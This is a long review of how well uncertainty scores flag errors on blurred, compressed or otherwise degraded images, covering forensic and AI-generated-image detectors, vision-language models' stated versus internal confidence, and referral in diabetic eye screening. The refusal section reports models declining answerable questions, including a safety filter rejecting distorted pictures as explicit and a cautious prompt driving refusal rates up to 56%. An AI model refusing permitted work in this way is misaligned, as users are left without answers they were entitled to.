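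Stronger blur was easier to detect. The AUROC for the Bayesian network's epistemic score was 0.50 at σ = 0.1, where the blur is too weak to change the pixels, 0.67 at σ = 0.5 and 0.99 at σ = 1.1. For JPEG compression, however, the AUROC peaked at 0.82 for quality 90 and then fell to 0.77 at quality 70 and 0.73 at quality 30, so the heaviest compression was among the hardest to detect. Pan and colleagues believe this is because the training photographs were already JPEGs, so compressed patches were fairly similar to the training data.

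These scores measure detection of damage, not of errors. Pan and colleagues don't give the accuracy on the damaged patches, so some of the missed patches may not have caused errors. The number-plate study and these three forensic studies all come from one laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg and share several methods.

### Images made by AI

Detecting AI-generated images has the added difficulty that new generators keep appearing. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish photographs from images generated by Stable Diffusion. It was 99.8% accurate on that generator but only 45% to 74% accurate on five others, because it classified most of their images as natural.

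The score used to catch these errors combined three kinds of uncertainty: entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, a variance that tends to grow with distance from the training images, and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the network's weights. A search procedure set how much each counted and the threshold for rejecting an answer, using only Stable Diffusion images and photographs. On the five unfamiliar generators, the score rejected about 70% of the wrong answers on average, ranging from 29% to 93%.

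The cost was high. These are the counts for the generator Midjourney, worked out from the published rates:

| Image and answer | Total | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, called natural | 5,983 | 4,059 | 1,924 |
| Photograph, called AI | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| AI image, called AI | 1,939 | 52 | 1,887 |
| AI image, called natural | 4,061 | 513 | 3,548 |

The system accepts only 39% of the images. Its accuracy on those is 89%, compared with 66% on all images. It rejects a third of the correctly judged photographs, although Yumlembam and colleagues describe it as keeping nearly all of them. It also rejects almost every fake that the network had caught, so an investigator who used only the accepted answers would learn of 52 fakes out of 6,000.

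Rejection is still informative, since the system rejected 91% of the Midjourney images and 32% of the photographs. But it gave little protection against faces from StyleGAN3. The network classified all 1,420 of them as natural, and the system accepted about 1,000 of those answers.

### Compressed and blurred fakes

Yumlembam and colleagues' main tests vary the generator but not the image quality. Several papers from 2026 vary image quality instead, though most of them measure only accuracy. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors under increasing JPEG compression, without retraining them. It reports accuracy with real and generated images weighted equally.

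| Detector | Quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 74.7% | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| DRCT | 73.4% | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| GAPL | 91.3% | 85.8% | 74.7% |
| CuRe (the paper's own) | 92.8% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

CuRe also kept 90.4% accuracy under blur with σ = 2. Other recent detectors are more fragile. In *AIGI-26* (2026), MAFDNet fell from about 88% accuracy to 60% at σ = 1 and to nearly 50% at σ = 2. Some traces of generation survive compression. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) passed real photographs through part of an image generator and found that this left an excess of very fine detail, which was still visible after compression at quality 60.

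Compression can also shift a detector's scores without mixing up their order. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) corrected the scores of already trained detectors, which raised the accuracy of one, AIDE, by 15 percentage points at JPEG quality 90. AIDE's scores must still have separated many real images from fake ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place.

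File formats can distort all such tests. If the real pictures in a collection are JPEGs and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG artefacts. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) concludes that this is why compression to quality 50 seemed to improve detection. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), re-encoding the test images roughly doubled one detector's calibration error, but only to 0.011, so calibration can hold up well when the detector doesn't depend on the format.

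Few deepfake studies have tested whether uncertainty identifies errors, as Gardoș (2026) points out in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*. Sharma, Ghasemigol and Motai (2026) tested this in *Architecture-Adaptive Uncertainty Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, using eleven networks trained on one collection of manipulated faces. On that collection, the correlation between combined uncertainty and errors was between 0.41 and 0.47. On two other collections it fell by 91% on average, and for seven of the networks the uncertainty ranking reversed on at least one of them. The collections differ in more than image quality, so compression may be only part of the cause.

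Sometimes the software around a detector produces the false certainty. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined their own system, which combines five scores from three detectors. In an early version, a detector that couldn't open an image returned 0, which the system treated as strong evidence that the image was real. They changed the system to treat such scores as missing, but when four of the five were missing and the last one pointed to "real", it gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. The system had never been trained on examples with missing scores. They prevented the error without retraining by requiring scores from at least two different detector designs before the system gave an answer.

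## Vision-language models and the gap between stated and internal confidence

Vision-language models reply in words, so a user can ask for a confidence level along with an answer. For many commercial models this is the only easy way to get a measure of uncertainty, because the companies running them often don't release the probabilities behind an answer. With open models, researchers can compare the stated confidence with those probabilities.

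### Two kinds of confidence

The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a softmax probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the question and the tokens it has already written. Internal confidence is the average probability of the T tokens in the answer:

$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\ \text{picture, question})$$

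Suppose a model names a dish in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.4, 1 and 1. The first token determines the dish, and the others only complete the name. The average probability is 0.80, which hides much of the model's doubt about the first token. Some researchers use the geometric mean, which gives 0.74. The score also depends on wording, so a model that divides its probability between "sofa" and "couch" gets a low score even if either word would be correct.

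Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for one. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its reply, and it need not match the token probabilities.

### The first test, on three older models

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) appears to be the first study to test models' stated confidence on deliberately damaged pictures. It tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The 78 questions were 36 everyday ones, 29 tricky ones about scenes in Japan, and 13 counting tasks. The researchers added Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression to the pictures at five severities and checked over 3,700 answers by hand.

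On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as damage increased, while average stated confidence stayed fairly level and was always higher than accuracy. Calibration error rose, though only a little under blur and JPEG compression. On the tricky questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly for all three models and all three corruptions.

GPT-4V correctly identified an ear tag when asked what was on a sheep, with 95% confidence. At noise severity 2 it found nothing unusual on the sheep, still with 95% confidence, and at severity 3 it gave the same wrong answer with 100%. Stated confidence did respond to image damage in some cases. As blur increased in a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's confidence fell from 90% to 70%, then rose to 75% when its answer changed to Lake Como in Italy.

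For the counting tasks, the models had to give ranges that would contain the true number 95% of the time. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the ranges contained it, even for undamaged pictures. The models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow.

Each average for the everyday questions comes from at most 36 answers. Borszukovszki and colleagues measured only averages and calibration, so their results don't show whether a model stated lower confidence on the answers it got wrong.

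### Refusals as a third signal

At high severities the models sometimes declined to answer, and Borszukovszki and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores. Refusing is therefore a form of selective prediction, and it can improve a model's calibration without changing the confidence it states. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 pictures and gets 60 right, a gap of 30 percentage points. If it refuses 20 of the 40 it would have got wrong, it is right on 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%, and the gap falls to 15 points.

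GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error on the tricky questions, but it also refused far more of them than the other two models, so part of its lead may come from refusals. The models were more likely to refuse heavily blurred pictures than noisy ones, which they sometimes described as pointillist paintings. Gemini's safety settings caused eight refusals, probably because the filter misclassified distorted pictures as explicit. The models refused only 11 times out of 624 in the counting tasks, where their ranges were worst.

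The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model refuses to answer as much as the picture does. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models the same questions about undamaged pictures twice, the second time with an instruction to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of the questions without the instruction and between 28% and 56% with it, depending on the question set. LLaVA-v1.6 never refused more than 13%. A clinic that used refusals as a sign of poor image quality would therefore have to test them with its own model and prompt.

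The 56% is probably too high. It comes from a dataset of questions about whether an object is in the picture, and the researchers counted any reply containing "not visible" as a refusal. When asked whether a picture contained a car, Qwen3-VL first answered "No" and then, under the cautious prompt, "Not visible", which may mean the same thing.

Gupta and Chakraborty also found that the models' output entropy was similar for the questions they refused and the ones they answered, so a refusal doesn't simply mean that entropy has passed some limit. The researchers then blurred the pictures heavily, with a radius of 30 pixels, and measured how much this lowered the raw score of the first token in the model's original reply. The score fell for refusals as well as for answers, so the picture was still influencing the models when they refused. The researchers don't report refusal rates for the blurred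 pictures, so it is unclear whether blur makes these models refuse more often.

### Both signals on the same answers

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and internal confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, two open models of about 2 billion parameters that can run on cheap hardware. For each of 100 food photographs, each model chose between four dishes. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of damage that imitate problems with phone pictures, each at three severities.

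Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The table shows how well each signal separated the model's wrong answers from its right ones.

| Condition | Accuracy | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| JPEG, quality 7 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
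| Strongest shrinking and re-enlarging | 0.92 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 0.92 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strongest low light | 0.22 | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of the model's internal confidence was between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition where the model made errors, except the strongest low light. Its stated confidence was often no better than guessing.

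Most of these figures come from very few errors. Ferdous describes the difference between the two signals as statistically robust in four conditions, including the undamaged photographs, because the signals' confidence intervals don't overlap. But Qwen2-VL made only one error in each of those conditions, and the intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, so they can't show how a different error would have ranked. The strongest motion blur and the strongest shrinking provide better evidence, because the model made seven and eight errors there and the intervals also don't overlap. At milder JPEG settings, stated confidence scored a perfect 1.00, but the model again made only one error.

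The prompt may partly explain why the stated confidence was constant. It contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85, and Qwen2-VL's stated values stayed close to that. Ferdous tried two other prompts on five photographs, but neither produced a usable number. Ferdous acknowledges that the chosen prompt may have influenced the results.

SmolVLM stated a confidence only once in 15 attempts with three prompts. Its internal confidence also predicted errors less well than Qwen2-VL's. SmolVLM's AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several could be due to chance.

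### Severe low light

The strongest low-light setting reduced brightness to 15% and added noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about what guessing among four dishes would give. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. Internal confidence also lost most of its usefulness for detecting errors, and its AUROC of 0.62 could be due to chance.

SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42, and its AUROC was 0.54. Its average internal confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.84, by far its lowest average across the 19 conditions. Someone watching the average over a whole batch might have noticed a problem, but a single answer's confidence was almost useless for judging whether that answer was right.

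Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which rescales confidence with one number fitted on undamaged pictures. Qwen2-VL was underconfident on those pictures, with a stated confidence of about 0.90 and an accuracy of 99%. The fitted temperature of 0.50 raised its confidence and reduced the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.002. If the stated confidence is treated as a two-class probability, this temperature changes 0.90 to 0.99 and 0.87 to 0.98. In severe low light, where stated confidence was 0.87 and accuracy was 0.22, the same correction made the model more overconfident, and the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. A temperature above 1 would have lowered confidence, but not below 0.5, so an error of at least 0.28 would have remained.

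The collapse may have been less severe than the first study reported. In a follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) retested the same model, apparently on the same photographs, and it got 60% right in severe low light. The follow-up accepted replies that gave only the name of a dish, which the first study may have marked as wrong. But at most 28 of the model's 1,900 replies in the follow-up lacked a stated confidence, so such replies probably can't explain all 38 extra correct answers. If the first study did mark some correct answers as wrong, its AUROC of 0.62 may also be too low.

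### Larger models and coarser weights

The follow-up compared three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 0.904 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.888 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 0.935 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

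Storing the small model's weights in 4 bits barely changed its accuracy but made its internal confidence much less useful. Ferdous concludes that the gap between stated and internal confidence widens as models grow, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap does increase with size between the two 4-bit versions, from 0.19 to 0.29, but the small 16-bit version has the widest gap, 0.39.

The larger model also coped better with low light. Ferdous set an internal-confidence threshold that let it answer 90% of the undamaged photographs, and kept that threshold for the damaged ones. In severe low light the model answered 39 of 100 photographs, all correctly. It would have passed the other 61 to a person, although its answers to 41 of them were correct. No errors in 39 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The small 4-bit model answered 65 of 100 photographs under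 severe glare and got 12 of those 65 wrong.

Internal confidence can be far less informative on open questions. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also in 4-bit form, on 2,000 questions about undamaged pictures. Its internal confidence averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Erol concludes that this confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept. It is useless as a probability, but tiny differences, such as between 0.9990 and 0.9999, could still rank correct answers above wrong ones. The study didn't measure AUROC, which would show whether they do.

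Blur lowered the same model's accuracy only slightly. Erol took 100 pictures that this model and the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M had both answered correctly, and blurred them with σ = 2. Each model then got three wrong. The blur was milder than σ = 2 suggests, because the 5 by 5 kernel cuts off the outer part of the Gaussian and leaves an effective width of about 1.3 pixels. Erol didn't measure confidence on the blurred pictures, and three errors would have been too few to judge it by.

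### Asking the same question ten times

Researchers without access to token probabilities can also ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, did this with 40 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scans and other medical images. Radiologists helped set two levels of damage for each of 18 types, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible. The models answered each question ten times, and confidence C depended on the entropy H of those answers across the K options:

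$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln K}$$

Liu and colleagues report that overconfidence grew as image damage increased. Accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points on average, from 39.6% on undamaged images to 36.6% on damaged ones, though they describe the fall as severe.

The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because C isn't an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. If a model chooses the same one of four options nine times out of ten, C is 0.77, not 0.9. Agreement can be high even when a model is repeating a mistake, as may have happened with the blurred number plates.

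### Tests of current models

No published test appears to compare the strongest current models' stated and internal confidence, answer by answer, on blurred or compressed photographs. Three studies from November 2026 cover parts of this question with recent commercial models.

Some of these models make very few errors under blur. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash copied 167 of 170 undamaged diagrams exactly, and the same number under Gaussian blur with σ = 3. JPEG compression caused more errors, with 153 copied exactly at quality 30 and 160 at quality 10. Because the model made only three errors under blur, testing whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong would take far more than 170 blurred diagrams.

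Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, had models predict their accuracy before answering any test questions. Each model was shown three sample questions with pictures at a given level of damage and predicted how many of 100 such questions it would get right. Nearly all of the 25 open models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but most predicted too large a drop, often to zero, even though accuracy on multiple-choice questions can't fall much below chance.

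GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much better predictions. Kim and Moon compared every prediction with a benchmark, the average drop measured in the other open models. Across blur, JPEG compression, noise and covered areas, the two commercial models' predictions were off by 2 and 3 percentage points more than this benchmark, compared with 15 points more for the open models. Models like these could give a rough idea of how much a type of damage matters, but not of which answers will be wrong.

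Kim and Moon also found a gap between the two signals when they looked at kinds of task, such as counting or reading charts. They tested whether confidence showed which kinds a model was unusually weak at, after allowing for how hard each kind is for models in general. For the open models, both correlations were weak, at 0.26 for internal confidence averaged over five answers per task and 0.13 for the confidence the models stated after answering. Token probabilities were available for only two of the six commercial models in the study, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

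Stated confidence was much more useful in a test of missing detail. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, which online services often shrink before the model receives them. They looked at questions that a model got wrong from the whole photograph but right when it also received enlarged sections, because lost detail had probably caused those errors. The answer options included one for "not enough detail to tell".

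| Model | Chose "not enough detail" | Wrong, with confidence of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% |

The two Claude models gave some warning in over 90% of these cases, either by choosing that option or by stating a confidence below 70. The Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer whenever they didn't choose the option. Vohra and Xu then sent the enlarged sections only after an unsure reply. With Claude, accuracy came within 1.4 percentage points of what always sending them achieved, using 62% to 70% of the image data. Stated confidence can therefore be useful in some models, though the results for Qwen2-VL might suggest otherwise. But the test covered shrinking, not blur or compression, and only one company's models gave a useful signal.

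Software that uses stated confidence also has to check what the number refers to. When Vohra and Xu showed the models pictures of printed codes that were too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol replied with high confidence in 98% of cases. Each of those replies said that the code was unreadable, and the high number was the model's confidence in that judgement. A program that checked only the number would have accepted the pictures.

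## Diabetic eye screening and the referral of doubtful photographs

Clinics that screen people with diabetes for eye disease already have procedures for unreadable photographs and difficult cases. These procedures show what has to happen after a model gives a warning. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels that feed the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early.

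### Grading a retinal photograph

A nurse or photographer takes pictures of each retina, and a trained grader looks for signs such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. The usual scale has five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (the stage at which fragile new vessels grow). Patients at the moderate level or above should see an eye specialist.

A photograph is ungradable when the grader can't see enough of the retina to choose a severity level. The examples in *Replication study* (2018), which repeated an earlier study of automated grading, are out of focus, too dark or too bright. Blur can hide the tiny bulges that mark early disease while the large vessels still look normal, so a mildly diseased eye may look healthy.

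The share of ungradable photographs varies a lot:

- In a French network of 40 screening centres, the average was 9.84%, according to *Instant automatic diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2019).
- In primary care clinics studied by a Temple University team, it was 42.5%, as The Hospitalist reports. Medical assistants took the pictures there, whereas the eye clinics in the same study had a trained photographer.
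- In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, it was only 0.2%, or four of 1,996 images.

Graders also disagree about which photographs are too poor to grade. For a large American collection released for a competition on the website Kaggle, one estimate of the ungradable share was about 10% and another was about 25%.

### Referring the most uncertain fifth

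In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) tested whether Monte Carlo dropout could be used to choose which of the Kaggle photographs a specialist should see. Their network gave a probability of disease on each pass. They used the average of these probabilities to classify the eye and the standard deviation to measure uncertainty. The network correctly classified one eye as healthy, with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly classified another as diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

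The researchers ranked 53,576 test photographs by uncertainty and removed the most uncertain. When even mild disease counted as diseased, referring 20% of the photographs to a specialist raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network would misclassify about 130. At most 80 of those errors would be among the 800 photographs it kept, so at least 50 would be among the 200 it referred, compared with about 26 if the 200 were chosen at random. The specialist would still review up to 150 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

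Leibig and colleagues also found that the most uncertain photographs were mostly of eyes close to the boundary between healthy and diseased. At an uncertainty threshold of 0.2, nearly 20% of the referred photographs came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of those not referred. High uncertainty was therefore partly a sign of cases that doctors would also find ambiguous.

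The referral test measured only errors. Leibig and colleagues expected some ungradable photographs to have high uncertainty, but wrote that the actual overlap was unclear. They did test the network on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which contain no retinas. The network's uncertainty on these pictures overlapped substantially with its uncertainty on the Kaggle photographs, while a separate detector using the network's internal features clearly distinguished the two sets. This suggests that dropout uncertainty is a poor flag for image quality, though blur might still raise uncertainty by hiding signs of disease.

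### The same test with photographs from India

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the test to more methods and to a second country. They trained networks on the American photographs to detect moderate or worse disease, then tested them on more American photographs and on 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment and were much noisier. The table gives accuracy on the photographs that remain after referral. SVI is the method that learns a range for each weight.

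| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of three with SVI | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

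Referring the half of 1,000 American photographs that dropout rated most uncertain would catch 78 of the 91 errors. Among Indian photographs, the same approach would catch about 72 of 132 errors, barely more than the 66 expected from referring half at random. The SVI ensemble was the least accurate of the four methods on American photographs but the best on Indian ones once half had been referred, so a clinic that chose its method using familiar photographs would have made a poor choice.

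This problem did not show up in the usual measure of diagnostic performance, the AUROC before any referral. Dropout's AUROC for separating diseased eyes from healthy ones was higher in India (0.940) than in the US (0.914). After 70% of the Indian photographs had gone to a specialist, the Indian figure fell to 0.653.

This benchmark also measures errors rather than image quality. The Indian photographs differ from the American ones in patients and cameras as well as noise, so the results don't show which difference made the predicted uncertainty less useful. Band and colleagues also varied the strength of the Gaussian smoothing they used to prepare every photograph, but this doesn't test whether uncertainty can identify the poor photographs in a mixed set.

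*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) also targets errors, using networks that trace the vessels of the retina and pass doubtful pixels to a person. The best combination passed on 25% of pixels and cut the error rate on the rest by about 80%. Comparing six flipped and rotated copies of each image detected wrong pixels better than 30 dropout passes did (AUROC 0.881 against 0.722) and was about three times as fast.

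*DRetNet* (Okuwobi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) names poor image quality as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and proposes using dropout to pick cases for review. To test whether this finds poor photographs, researchers need an expert to judge the quality of each one. The DR|GRADUATE study had such judgments, but the averages it reported don't show how many poor photographs a given uncertainty threshold would catch.

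### Google's system in Thai clinics

Accuracy on the remaining photographs does not measure how a referral affects the patient and the clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using Google's screening system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The system could in principle return a result in ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%.

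Google's screening model rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the clinics, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

The rejections came from this quality threshold rather than from uncertainty about the diagnosis, but an uncertainty threshold that rejected as many photographs would cause similar problems. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the trip unnecessary. They also sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet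 connections added to the delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

A rejection rate per photograph also understates the share of patients affected. If each patient needs one good photograph per eye and a fifth of photographs are rejected, independently of each other, 36% of patients (1 − 0.8²) have at least one rejected. That share is lower if the same patients tend to have both photographs rejected, for instance because they have small pupils.

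Google's researchers responded by having eye specialists review ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records, so a rejection no longer automatically meant a trip for the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede also notes that clinicians differ in which photographs they consider gradable, depending on their equipment and experience. A fixed threshold will therefore sometimes reject a photograph that the clinician present can read.

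The system also let nurses identify a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals, and one nurse working alone had screened 1,000 patients with it. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide and has licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand.

### How many flags would be right?

A clinic planning its workload needs to know how many of the flagged photographs are degraded. Suppose it takes 10,000 photographs, of which 500 are degraded, and sets a threshold that flags 80% of the degraded photographs and 10% of the clean ones. It then flags 400 degraded photographs and 950 clean ones, so about 30% of the 1,350 flagged photographs are degraded.

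In general, if a share π of the images is degraded, the threshold catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

The table keeps the same threshold and changes only how common degraded images are.

| Degraded images | Degraded, flagged | Clean, flagged | All flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
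| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1,014 | 2% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 1,070 | 7% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 1,350 | 30% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 1,700 | 47% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 67% |

In a clinic with roughly the French rate of ungradable photographs, nearly half of the flags would be correct. If the clinic then trained its photographers and cut that rate to 1%, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms, even though the threshold's error rates had not changed. For half of the flags to be correct at the 1% rate, the threshold would have to wrongly flag only 0.8% of clean images while still catching 80% of the degraded ones.

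The invented threshold is also fairly good. If the scores of clean and degraded images follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of degraded images while falsely flagging 10% of clean ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The purpose-built quality check in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* performed about as well, reaching 0.934 on 200,136 retinal images.

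Predictive entropy scored only 0.686 in Chau and colleagues' tests on small damaged photographs. Assuming bell curves again, a clinic using a score that weak would have to flag 56% of the clean images to catch 80% of the degraded ones. The clinic with 500 degraded images would then flag about 5,700 images, 7% of which would be degraded. Entropy may do better or worse on retinal images, but a clinic should measure its performance before relying on it.

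### Three places to put the warning

A quality check can run before the diagnostic model. The network with the AUROC of 0.934 works this way and also identifies the type of defect, with an AUROC of 0.938 for artefacts, 0.920 for lack of clarity and 0.968 for a wrongly framed view. Such a check can prompt another picture while the patient is still there. But because it rates image quality without regard to the diagnosis, it can reject a photograph with a dark corner even when bleeding is obvious in the middle.

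Discarding the rejected photographs could also hide disease. In *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, fatty deposits or leakage in the retina were reported in 24.6% of poor photographs from one eye centre and 7.2% of good ones. At another centre, the figures were 25.2% and 18.1%. An AI system appears to have made these diagnoses, and poor image quality may have caused some false alarms. There is still good reason to expect a real difference, because cataracts and bleeding inside the eye make the retina harder to photograph.

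A second option is to apply an uncertainty threshold after the model has run, as Leibig and colleagues tested. This doesn't require photographs with quality labels, and it can also catch hard cases in sharp photographs. But it misses confident errors, such as when the model labels a ruined photograph "healthy" with low uncertainty.

The third option estimates the chance of an error from measured defects in the input. Kläs and Sembach introduced this as an "uncertainty wrapper", a separate program around a finished model, and used traffic-sign recognition as their example. *Artificial Intelligence*, from Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute that develops the method, divides uncertainty by source: the model's own limits, poor input, and use of the model in a situation it was not built for.

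The wrapper handles poor input with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts images into groups. Suppose a clinic measures sharpness on a scale from 0 to 100 and tests its model on 1,200 photographs with known diagnoses. The model makes 20 errors on the 1,000 photographs with sharpness above 50 and 60 errors on the other 200. A new photograph with sharpness 70 then gets an estimated error rate of 2%, and one with sharpness 30 gets an estimated error rate of 30%, whatever confidence the model reports.

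Small groups need more caution. If a group contains n test photographs and the model makes no errors on them, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is

$$u = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives an upper limit of 14% for 20 photographs and 1% for 300. The wrapper also outputs upper limits. In a traffic-sign example from Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, the model detects a 50 speed limit with 99.99% confidence. The wrapper also uses a rain sensor and a GPS signal, and its upper limit on the chance of error is 0.2% in one situation, 1.7% in another and 100% in a third, where it gives no assurance.

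The groups have hard edges, so in the clinic's example a photograph with a sharpness of 51 gets an error rate of 2% and one with 49 gets 30%, though they look the same. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) examines ways to soften these jumps. The wrapper also gives a sharp photograph of a borderline eye the same 2% as one of an obviously healthy eye, unless the developers include the model's own uncertainty among its inputs.

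| Design | What developers need | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check before the model | Photographs that experts have graded for quality | Hard cases in good photographs |
| Uncertainty threshold after the model | A threshold tested on the clinic's own photographs | Confident errors |
| Wrapper with measured defects | A measurement of each defect, and enough test photographs that have it | Defects nobody measured, and hard cases in good photographs |

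### A new photograph or an expert

Of the 1,350 flagged images in the workload example, 400 are degraded and need to be retaken. If the clinic retakes all 1,350, it repeats 950 photographs unnecessarily, and a borderline eye will still be borderline in the second picture. If it sends them all to a specialist, 400 of the pictures may not show the signs of disease. A single uncertainty score can't separate the two groups. Because the highest uncertainties in the Kaggle test were mostly near the boundary between healthy and diseased, referral to a specialist is probably the better default for images flagged by such a score.

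Staff have to decide quickly whether to retake a photograph, since a second one is easy to take only while the patient is still in the chair. *A Deep Learning System for Automated Quality Evaluation of Optic Disc Photographs* suggests building the quality check into the camera, which would also avoid the slow uploads that delayed the Thai clinics.

Some poor photographs can't be improved by retaking them. Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, caused all four ungradable images in the study of 1,996. These patients need an eye examination, and taking more photographs would only delay it. But if most of the poor photographs come from one site, as in the Temple study, the people who take them may need training.

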